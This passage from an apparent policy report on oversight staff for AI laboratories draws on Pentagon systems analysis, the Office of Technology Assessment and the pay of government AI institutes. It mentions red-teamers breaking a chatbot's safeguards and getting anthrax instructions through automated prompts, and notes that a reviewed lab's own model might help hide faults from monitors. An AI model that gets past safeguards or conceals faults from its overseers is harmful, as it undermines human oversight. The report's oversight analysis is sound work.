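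In the dispute over missile defence, knowledge and will conflicted. In the mid-1960s, the Army wanted to defend American cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through their calculations together. They had to agree on the figures or write down exactly where they disagreed, with the evidence and how much the disagreement affected the results. They started with dozens of disagreements and found that most hardly mattered. The important disagreement was over how the Soviet Union would respond, which few people had been discussing. If it built more missiles, the defence would save few lives. The office's studies found that deaths would be very high whether the Army defended no cities, 25 or 52.

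McNamara accepted this, but the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted a missile defence. In a September 1967 speech, he explained why a shield against the Soviet Union would not work, then announced a small one against China that would cost about $5 billion. The analysts had failed to stop the project, but they probably helped to keep it small by giving Johnson more reasons to limit it. A full system might have cost eight times as much.

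Knowledge cannot replace the will to act, but it can help a reluctant leader make a less bad decision and give a willing one the arguments to win. Eliot Cohen's "unequal dialogue" also requires both, since the civilian must know what to ask and be ready to insist. Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC has delayed models suggests that it has some will to act, so it could probably make use of better knowledge. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would hold firm over a delay that cost the company billions of dollars.

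Giving the findings to more than one overseer can partly remedy a lack of will to act on them. Congress did this with the testing office, and after 2025 it could learn what the cuts had done from both the office's reports and its own auditors. This was not enough to restore the staff, but Hegseth could not make the cuts quietly. A staff working for the SSC might also send its findings to California's Attorney General, at least when the committee rejected its advice on a serious danger.

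### What a laboratory's board could copy

McNamara's analysts had a leader who used their work, a fixed place in the decision process, and access to the services' data. The fixed place would be the easiest for a board to copy. The SSC could decide not to vote on any release until it had a memo from its staff and a written answer from management. It could do the same for large training runs and dangerous internal tests, if its approval right over development reaches that far. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would find this harder because it doesn't approve models. Its closest equivalent to a regular decision is electing directors, and a staff report on how well the board had overseen safety would be useful before each election.

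A board cannot guarantee that its future members will want to hear from a staff, but it can appoint a chair who does and hire a head of staff senior enough for the laboratory's research leaders to take seriously. The board would still have less influence than McNamara, who controlled the military services' budgets and could reward a service that cooperated, whereas the SSC can mostly only say no or set conditions.

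Access to data would be the hardest part to copy. The services worked for McNamara, so he could order them to hand over their studies, and their rivalry gave the Navy a reason to point out what the Air Force had left out. The SSC belongs to a nonprofit and would be asking a company for its logs. Its best leverage is to refuse approval until the logs arrive. The staff should also keep their own copies of the test records they rely on, in secure storage that the committee controls, so that they don't lose access during a dispute as the Pentagon's testers did when a contract stopped.

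## Does such a staff last? The Office of Technology Assessment

The Pentagon's analysts lost influence when a new Secretary wanted less from them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974 to advise Congress on science and technology, had some protection against this because it answered to twelve legislators, half from each party. It earned a good reputation with both parties, but Congress closed it in 1995, saving about $22 million a year.

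### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress had to vote on missile defences, a supersonic airliner and the space programme. Most of its technical advice came from the executive branch, which was asking for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. The directors of an AI laboratory are in much the same position when they ask its managers whether a model is safe.

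Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House science subcommittee, began proposing a congressional office in 1967. Members of Congress were already losing trust in what the Johnson administration told them about Vietnam, and they soon had similar doubts about the Nixon administration. During the 1972 debate Chuck Mosher, a Republican, said that the executive agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

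Some of OTA's supporters mainly wanted early warning of harm from new technologies, especially to the environment. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, Kunkle (1995) argued that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch mattered more, and that Congress therefore kept tight control of the office. OTA mostly answered committees' questions and did much less to look for dangers that nobody in Congress had asked about.

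### How the office worked

The 1972 act put a Technology Assessment Board in charge, with three members of each party from each chamber. Its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. A separate council of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board.

Executive departments had to give the office information when it asked, and the board could issue subpoenas, though it apparently never did. But the act barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff had to rely on other people's experiments.

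At first, board members could place their own aides on the staff. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) describes the dispute this caused in 1977, when Senator Edward Kennedy chaired the board. Daddario, by then OTA's director, resigned, and a Republican left the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied this, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out.

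The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took control of hiring. He recalled that when one senator threatened to halve the budget if he did so, he replied that he would rather have half the budget and some credibility. An overseer can evidently damage its own staff's independence, even when the people the staff study have no say in hiring. An OpenAI board member who placed an ally on the staff of the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could do the same.

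Jack Gibbons, a physicist, replaced Peterson in 1979 and ran the office until 1993. He worked to keep it out of political fights. A committee chair who wanted a study needed the agreement of the committee's senior member from the minority party. The office's reports set out several policies Congress might adopt but did not recommend one.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for its last decade, though temporary workers and contractors brought the total to nearly 200. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports a year, each costing around half a million dollars, and consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts. Including shorter papers, it produced about 750 publications altogether.

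### The polygraph study

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs, or lie detectors, more widely to find officials who leaked classified information. Congress asked OTA whether the machines worked, as The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* recounts. A full OTA study usually went through these stages:

1. A committee chair requested it, with the senior minority member's agreement.
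2. The board approved the request.
3. A small team gathered evidence, with help from an advisory panel that included people who disagreed about the subject.
4. Outside experts reviewed the draft.
5. OTA published the report and a short summary, and its staff briefed committees.

The polygraph team reviewed existing research, from both simulations and real investigations, and ran no experiments of its own. It found that polygraphs used in criminal cases detected lies better than chance but made a significant number of errors. According to Keiper, the team found no scientific validity in using them to screen employees for security. The machines could register stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it.

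Congress blocked the administration's plan while it considered the evidence. It drew on the study again for the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stopped most private employers from testing their workers. But the act exempted government agencies, so it did not protect the officials Reagan had wanted to test.

Few OTA reports had such a visible effect. Most helped committees decide which questions to ask, and some persuaded Congress to drop a bill, an effect that is harder to trace. In 1980 Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb to its source. The manufacturers called the markers costly and ineffective. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised concerns about safety and cost, and Congress decided against requiring them. The manufacturers got the result they wanted, but Congress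 had an independent assessment and did not have to rely on their claims. A laboratory's overseers would often use a staff this way, to check the company's claims, because the company will sometimes be right.

The office may also have paid for itself. In 1994 it examined a plan by the Social Security Administration to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. Keiper writes that working from the options in OTA's report saved Congress several hundred million dollars, enough to cover OTA's budget for more than ten years. Some of the credit belongs to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had already found problems with the plan.

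### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. The following March, Senator Connie Mack, whose subcommittee handled that spending, said he intended to end OTA's funding, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *On the Edge* (1995).

Cost was the weakest argument for closing OTA, which took only about 1% of Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who led the equivalent House subcommittee, admitted that the office had done a good job, but said that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others could take over its work. None of them did quite the same thing. GAO's staff were mostly auditors, and the Congressional Research Service mostly answered members' questions within days or weeks. The National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisers, usually recommended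 one policy, but members often wanted to compare several.

The complaint about speed was better founded. OTA typically took 18 to 24 months to finish a report, which was too slow for a committee that had to vote the next month. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said the office had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Julie Gorte, who had worked there, told Keiper that it dealt with "termites in the basement" rather than a wolf at the door. Some reports did prove useful years later. When someone posted anthrax to Congress and several news organisations in 2001, members turned to a report on biological weapons that OTA had published eight years before.

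Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased towards Democrats, though few said so publicly. They remembered the row over Kennedy and resented the office's reports doubting that Reagan's missile defence would work. Democrats had controlled the House for as long as OTA existed, so their chairmen had requested much of its work, and even an honest answer to a Democrat's question could look partisan. Other evidence suggests that OTA was fair. Its reports on deregulation had annoyed Democrats. In 1984 a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the staff who worked on missile defence of political bias. The same paper called the office's function important and its quality control as careful as that of its sister agencies.

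*OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* (Sternberg) reported at the time that the House, under Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, narrowly voted to cut OTA's budget by about a third and move it into the Library of Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the move because it thought the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library, would be harmed. Congress finally gave OTA only enough money to wind up its affairs, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Gingrich still gets much of the blame for the closure. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), for example, links it to his dislike of the office.

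### Why neutrality did not save it

In the 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bimber argued that OTA stayed neutral to survive. Experts who work for one leader, as many do in the executive branch, have a reason to support that leader's policies. OTA's experts worked for many members of Congress who disagreed with one another, and a report that pleased one party could make enemies in the other. It was safer to give both parties the same evidence and recommend nothing. On this view, the experts were neutral more because of how Congress was organised than because of their professional ethics.

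The strategy did win OTA respect. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of those who replied called the office very useful and nobody called it useless. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a joint study by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution. The study found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided taking firm positions on policy.

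But few members had much to lose if the office closed. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) argues that Congress chose to abolish OTA because it had a tiny budget, a low profile and no constituency to defend it. The new majority wanted to show that it could abolish an agency, and powerful interests protected most of the others.

Neutrality probably made this worse, because OTA's reports made no recommendations and so nobody could credit them with a victory. OTA also worked mostly for committee chairs, so the many members who had arrived in 1993 and 1995 hardly knew it. And Congress could pass any law without an OTA report, whereas members need the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what their bills would cost because the budget rules depend on them.

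The missile-defence reports clearly did OTA some damage, but a majority of the House, under a Speaker who disliked the office, was still willing to keep a smaller version of it. That vote fits Bimber's account better than the argument that OTA failed because it was not neutral enough and lost the Republican support it needed. Neutrality may also have helped OTA survive the 1980s, when Republicans held the White House and, for six years, the Senate. It offered reasonable protection against members who objected to OTA's work, but not much against members who simply needed something to cut.

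### What replaced it

For a short time after the closure, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies. GAO then began to take on the work, starting with a 2002 pilot study of fingerprint scanning and other biometric technology at the borders. It had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it created a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140.

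Duffany reports that GAO published close to 40 assessments between 2019 and September 2025, or about six a year. It also produces shorter papers, including a two-page explainer on AI agents, and advises members and their staff directly. This output is respectable, but GAO has many other duties, and OTA published several times as many reports a year.

Being part of a large agency gives the team some protection, since Congress would find GAO much harder to abolish than OTA. But cuts to GAO can also affect the team. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%, and Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that he would have to curtail investment in science and technology. Congress eventually kept GAO's funding flat. Daniel Schuman, who has studied Congress's need for technical advice, wants an independent office with its own line in the budget. That would prevent GAO's managers from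 spending the money on audits, but a separate line is also easier for Congress to delete, as it did with OTA's.

In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the scientific advice it receives, and the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that studies government, completed it the next year. The Academy found that members needed more technical help just as they had fewer people to provide it. Committee staff had shrunk by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and those who remained had less time to absorb advice. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It also proposed a new office under a congressional science adviser, which would help committees recruit experts and look out for coming developments.

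The Academy did not consider whether to bring back OTA. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, told Congress that this was not because the panel thought revival a terrible idea. He doubted that members would keep supporting a revived OTA, because Congress had chosen not to bring it back for about 25 years. According to Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman who has led several attempts to revive OTA, Congress increased funding for the two existing agencies but did not create the new office.

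### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could restart OTA by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. Takano and his colleagues introduced bills to update the office in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none passed.

AI has since become their main example of why Congress needs OTA. In September 2023 a group of legislators warned, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2023), that companies would supply the technical advice if Congress had none of its own. This seems to be happening. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, the same amount that 34 House Democrats requested for OTA that May.

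On 29 October 2026, Takano, three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a new bill. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes its terms, many of which address the complaints of 1995. Any member of Congress could ask the new Congressional Office of Technology for help without the board's approval and get a reply within 14 days. The board would still approve major studies and try to balance the number it undertook for each party. Each year the office would publish figures showing whose requests it had completed. It could also borrow experts from universities and companies for up to a year, with measures to limit conflicts of interest.

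The bill specifies no funding (FedScoop, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*), and it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. A later version may do better, because Democrats won both chambers in November and most of OTA's recent supporters are Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But if Democrats revived OTA without many Republicans, it would start with the same reputation for partisanship that hurt the old office.

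### Lessons for overseers of AI laboratories

OTA's pace would be far too slow for a laboratory. If major models come out about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, a study lasting 18 to 24 months would miss five or six releases. A 14-day deadline is more realistic, but the quality of a rushed answer depends on what the staff already know. In OTA's early years, critics complained that it wrote too many short papers and neglected long-term questions, though they later complained of the opposite. The SSC's staff would need to continuously study how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and draw on that work when a release is two weeks away.

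OTA still exists in law but has no funding, so a legal mandate alone does not keep a staff in place. OpenAI's agreement with California would allow its nonprofit a technical staff but does not require one, so a later board could dismiss the staff without breaking the agreement. Funding the staff for several years at a time would help, as would a promise by the board to give California's Attorney General its reasons before making an early cut. A public agency could pay its experts from a fee on the laboratories, so that their budget would not depend on an annual vote, though legislators could still repeal the fee.

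The SSC has far fewer members than Congress, so a few departures could leave no one on the committee who valued its staff. The staff might be safer if the corporation's independent directors and the Attorney General could also ask them for help. By Bimber's reasoning, working for several overseers would also give the staff a reason to be fair to each. But the staff would get more requests, and more people would handle confidential information. Requiring a staff memo before each vote on a release would be a simpler protection, because directors who wanted to abolish the staff would first have to change how they approve models.

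OTA's neutrality would be the hardest thing to copy, because OTA informed a legislature, while this staff would be checking a company. OTA could study polygraphs from published research, and experts were mostly glad to help. A staff checking OpenAI would need internal records that the company might not want to share. It would also have to reach conclusions about particular models. A set of policy options would not help directors who ask whether the monitors were running during a test.

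Republicans held OTA's bluntest conclusions, on missile defence, against it years later. A laboratory's overseers would want equally blunt conclusions several times a year, about products worth billions of dollars. Their staff would therefore need stronger protection than OTA had, and perhaps a different professional tradition. In 1995 Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on OTA's board, defended the office by contrasting its scientists with GAO's staff, who had the habits of auditors. An overseer would also want some auditors to compare a company's claims with its records, as long as they worked beside people who understood the models.

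## Can overseers recruit and pay the people they need?

People who can test a frontier model have well-paid alternatives to working for an overseer. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a "head of preparedness" to help it prepare for the risks of its own models, at a base salary of up to $555,000. It hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, as Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (2026). Salary is often the smaller part of such people's pay. At the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large grants probably raise that average, and the shares did not yet have a public market price.

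### What governments pay

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science department, tests leading models before their release. Its job advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, listed jobs at five pay levels for people to attack the safeguards on AI models. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary, and at the top level the allowance makes up almost half of total pay.

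| Post | Yearly pay | In dollars, at $1.33 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Up to $555,000, before any shares | $555,000 |
| UK institute, highest level | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| UK institute, middle level | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| UK institute, lowest level | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 |
| Top of the general US federal scale, 2026 | $197,200 | $197,200 |

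The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at the highest level. Even so, OpenAI's advertised maximum is nearly three times the institute's, and OpenAI also offers shares, which widen the gap.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, hired many of its first technology specialists on temporary contracts. Basic pay on such contracts starts at roughly €50,000 a year, though EU staff pay little tax and those who move to Brussels usually get an allowance. The office offered about €13,500 to €15,000 a month for the post of lead scientific adviser.

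The American and British governments cap pay at almost the same level, so the caps cannot explain why Britain has built the much larger team. An American engineer gives up more by joining the government, because laboratories in San Francisco pay more than most employers in London. But the British institute has also had more money, steadier political support and more freedom to publish.

### What the three bodies have built

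The AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* says its recruits came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

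The institute's leadership has been less stable. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. The institute's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist in June, as a former chief scientist. In October the institute invited expressions of interest in the role of research director. This was one of only eight listings on its vacancies page, four of which were such invitations rather than definite jobs. Hiring may speed up, because the government has promised the institute another £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

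The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts this year's half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. With the loan, the total is about $15 million, or roughly a sixth of what Britain spends. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one.

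The US centre attracted good people. Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety before he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and gave up evaluating models for the government. But in their safety documents for the GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The centre may have reported some privately, so this is only a rough measure of its work.

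The EU's office needs technical staff most, because it is the only one of the three that can fine developers. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 people, but that total included lawyers, economists and policy staff, and only some of the others worked on the most capable models. Its temporary contracts last six years at most, so specialists who don't find a permanent post will have to leave at about the time they know the companies best.

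The office's workload could also grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that regulators had implicitly counted on a few large companies leading the field, since only they could afford the biggest training runs. If cheaper methods let more companies build frontier models, an office that can barely follow five developers might have to follow fifteen.

### Why people accept less, and why they leave

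Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the British institute, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He was 25 when the New York Times visited. A laboratory would be unlikely to let someone that young lead a team that attacks every major company's models. The institute's adverts promise early responsibility, access to several developers' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and research without pressure to make a product. Most laboratory employees can study only their own company's unreleased models. The chance to publish also matters to researchers, who build their reputations on papers and may want to return to a university.

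An overseer can recruit from the top of the field without matching the best offer, because some people will give up a great deal of money when they are worried about AI. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he moved because he took the risk from superintelligent AI so seriously. Cases like his are weak evidence of how common such moves are, since people who stay at a laboratory for the money rarely announce it.

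Recruiting on mission alone can make a staff look biased. If everyone took a large pay cut because they feared a catastrophe, executives would say the staff had decided against a release before testing the model. A board could reduce this problem by also hiring people who come for other reasons, such as an experienced auditor or a security engineer who enjoys breaking into systems.

A government can quickly waste these attractions, as happened at the American centre. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre still had no permanent head. Two former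 officials told the Associated Press that officials there had by then been informally instructed to report to a White House office.

A higher salary would not have fixed any of this. Burns's removal is particularly damaging because the job nearly requires experience at a laboratory. If that experience can also be a reason for dismissal, good candidates will hesitate to leave a secure post, even for acceptable pay.

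GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions British staff's frustration with rigid promotion rules. The civil service usually promotes people who manage others, which does not suit a researcher who is excellent at finding faults in models but does not want to run a team. The institute partly addresses this by hiring scientists as well as managers at senior pay grades.

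### Ways round civil-service pay

American financial regulators had a similar staffing problem. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, lost about 15% of its lawyers, accountants and examiners, more than twice the rate for comparable government jobs. Congress had exempted the main bank regulators from the general government pay scale in 1989, and it exempted the SEC in 2002. The regulators still pay far less than Wall Street, but a lawyer who stays now gives up somewhat less income.

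Congress could give the AI centre the same authority. This would do the least harm to its independence, because staff would hold permanent government jobs and owe nothing to another employer. But the authority would be of little use without money for the higher salaries. At $197,200 each, plus 30% for pensions and other benefits, $10 million would cover 39 people and leave nothing for computers. At the top of OpenAI's advertised range, it would cover 18, not counting benefits.

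Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The government already has several ways to do this. A 1970 law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. The staff keep their old jobs and often their old salaries. Tech Force, a programme the administration announced in December 2025, aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years. Companies including OpenAI agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards.

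Staff on two-year tours bring recent knowledge, but they may spend much of the first year learning how the agency works and getting access to systems. They also start looking for their next job before they leave. Overseers should prefer evaluators on loan from universities when they can get them, because these evaluators have less reason to please a laboratory than those who expect to work there next. Overseers also need a few permanent employees who remember what a company promised three years earlier.

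Fellowships have similar limits, and their outside funding creates another. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and newer programmes place AI specialists in government. One of these, the Horizon fellowship, drew criticism in 2023 because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with strong views on AI risk that had also given money to OpenAI. Even if a fellow is fair-minded, a company that dislikes the fellow's findings can cite the funder as a reason to dismiss them.

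### Charging the industry

A levy on AI developers could pay for permanent staff without a yearly budget fight. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to make the US centre permanent, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million because House rules limit what it can authorise. If six developers split $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, which is small for companies of their size.

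A regulator with few payers may start to worry about losing one. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its income in the years before that bank failed in 2008. Senate investigators later found that the regulator had identified serious problems at the bank and failed to act on them. If six payers contributed equally, each would supply about 17%, a larger share than Washington Mutual's.

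Savings banks could sometimes switch to another regulator by changing their licence, taking their fees with them. A developer that had to pay the levy wherever it was based in the country would be less able to threaten the agency with a loss of income. Legislators could also fix the rate in law and let the agency keep a reserve, so that it would not have to dismiss anyone if one company failed or left.

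The EU already charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. The fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. The same formula would be a poor choice for AI, because a laboratory can spend tens of billions of dollars on computing and lose money for years. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal to base contributions on capital spending would avoid this problem. A levy also needs careful drafting. In 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt the calculation method.

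### What a board has to decide

Company boards and the nonprofits that oversee them do not have to follow a public pay scale, so OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could match the company's salaries if the nonprofit's board agreed. Shares are harder to handle because an engineer who holds OpenAI shares is likely to gain when a profitable release goes ahead on time, while one who holds Anthropic shares might gain a little when OpenAI is late.

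The simplest rule is to pay staff in cash and make them sell their shares in any AI laboratory. This could deter the people a board wants. Suppose a recruit in California owns $5 million of shares that originally cost her almost nothing. If she sold them all at once, she could owe about $1.8 million in tax that she might otherwise have deferred for years. Federal officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or broad investment funds. A board's employees have no such right, so the board might need to lend her money for the tax or let her sell over two or three years.

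A recruit who holds shares in an AI laboratory may need the company's permission to sell them if they have no public market. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. A board should still get a written promise that the company will treat the board's staff at least as well as other shareholders when it decides who may sell.

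The committee should set bonuses itself. If the company's personnel department ranks the staff alongside its own engineers, the company's managers will have something like the power over them that Boeing's managers had over the people who approved Boeing's aircraft. A bonus for each fault found would produce long lists of trivial ones, and staff whose bonuses depended on the company's results would have a reason to keep quiet about faults. The safest choice may be a high fixed salary, with small bonuses for tests that others can repeat and predictions that prove correct.

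The last decision is where staff may work after they leave. An engineer who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason to go easy on the company while overseeing it. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining another employer, so the committee probably could not ban such a move in its contracts. It could instead ask OpenAI to wait two years before hiring anyone who leaves the staff. Recruits would want something in return, such as six months' pay while they look for work elsewhere.

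### A budget for ten people

The estimate below is for a staff large enough to follow training runs and internal tests as well as releases. It uses OpenAI's advertised maximum for the head of the staff and the company's reported average for share-based pay. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Head of staff | $555,000 | 0.56 |
| Six researchers and engineers | $450,000 each | 2.70 |
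| Three auditors and analysts | $250,000 each | 0.75 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of salaries | 0.80 |
| Cash in place of shares | $1.5 million each for the head and the six technical staff | 10.50 |
| Computing | Repeated tests of several models | 5.00 |
| Secure offices, lawyers and outside specialists | | 3.00 |
| **Total** | | **23.31** |

OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That figure is already out of date and probably far too low, but even against it the staff would cost about 0.12% of revenue, or ten hours' worth. If the true costs were double those assumed in the table, the staff would still cost less than a day's revenue. Without the cash paid in place of shares, the total falls to $12.8 million. The nonprofit's right to use the corporation's resources might also cover most of the computing.

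A ten-person staff for one board would cost more than twice the regular yearly budget of the US centre, which is supposed to examine every leading developer. Lack of money is therefore a weak excuse for a board to have no staff, though Anthropic's trustees might still have to argue with the company over the expense.

### The supply of people

A board that offers $2 million a year may still find very few people who fit the job. Candidates need to understand how companies train and test frontier models, write clearly for directors, and stay calm when a famous researcher tells them they are wrong. OpenAI filled its preparedness post by hiring a safety specialist from Anthropic, which left Anthropic with one fewer. A board that hired the best evaluator from the company it oversees might even make things worse for a while, because the company's own tests would suffer.

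More employers will soon be looking for technical staff. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If each company's board also hired ten people, the boards would need 60 in total, more than half the number the British institute counts as technical staff. The institute took about three years to reach its present size.

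The supply of qualified people can grow, though not by next spring. The British institute takes junior researchers and can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. Overseers could spend more on both instead of all bidding for the same fifty people. They also don't need a frontier specialist for every task. In the budget above, three of the ten staff are auditors and analysts, and at least one of the engineers could come from ordinary computer security. Within weeks of starting, such people could check whether monitors were running or whether a company had kept a promise.

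### How far AI tools reduce the number needed

Checking AI agents takes a lot of reading. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that examining only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. Even if an agent has booked the right flight, somebody still has to look at each step it took. Forty attempts at a cybersecurity test, of up to eight hours each, can produce up to 320 hours of activity. An engineer who could skim the records ten times faster than the agent produced them would need four working days to review 320 hours from one test.

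A model can read all the transcripts in much less time than a person and mark the passages that look odd. Tools already help small teams do more. When the New York Times visited the British institute, four experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. Such attacks suit automation because a person can easily see whether one has worked. It is much harder to tell whether a summary of a thousand transcripts has left out the important one. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack found that their agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Staff could test their tools by hiding known faults in old transcripts and counting how many the tools find.

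The staff would also have to choose whose model to use. OpenAI's own model might share the weaknesses of the model under review or, in the worst case, help to hide them. Sending OpenAI's logs to a rival's model would understandably alarm the company. An openly available model running on the committee's own computers avoids both problems, but it would usually be less capable.

Laboratories also use AI to speed up their research, so the number of experiments to check will probably grow as the tools for checking them improve. People would still have to decide which tests matter, negotiate for missing records, and answer directors' questions about a recommendation to delay. Good tools might let ten people cover training runs and internal tests that would otherwise take thirty, but a committee that relied on them to get by with two people would struggle as soon as one resigned.

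## Who may see the secrets: clearance and confidentiality

The engineers a board hires still need permission to see the information they were hired to check. Trade secrets, such as training methods and model weights, belong to the laboratory, which can show them to anyone it likes, so a board can negotiate access for its staff. Governments control classified information, and a laboratory that holds some may not show it even to its own directors without government approval.

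Laboratories already do defence work. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Anthropic announced versions of Claude for officials who work in classified settings. Some of what such models do, including some of their failures, will be secret.

### How a US security clearance works

The rules on clearance for contractors are in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The procedure has roughly six steps:

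1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, sponsors the company, which must need secret information for government work.
2. The government clears the company, along with its most senior manager and its security officers.
3. The company requests clearance for an employee or consultant whose tasks on a classified contract require it, and that person fills in a long questionnaire.
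4. Investigators check the applicant's records and carry out interviews if they need to.
5. Officials decide whether giving this person access is clearly consistent with national security.
6. The person signs a secrecy agreement, and may then see only the information that their work requires (their "need to know").

A private board has no role in this process. The company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and may not build a reserve of cleared people for possible later use. Staff of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would work for the nonprofit, so the corporation could request clearances for them only if it took them on as consultants. It would then treat them as its own employees for security purposes. They could normally read secret material only on the corporation's premises, and the committee could not keep copies.

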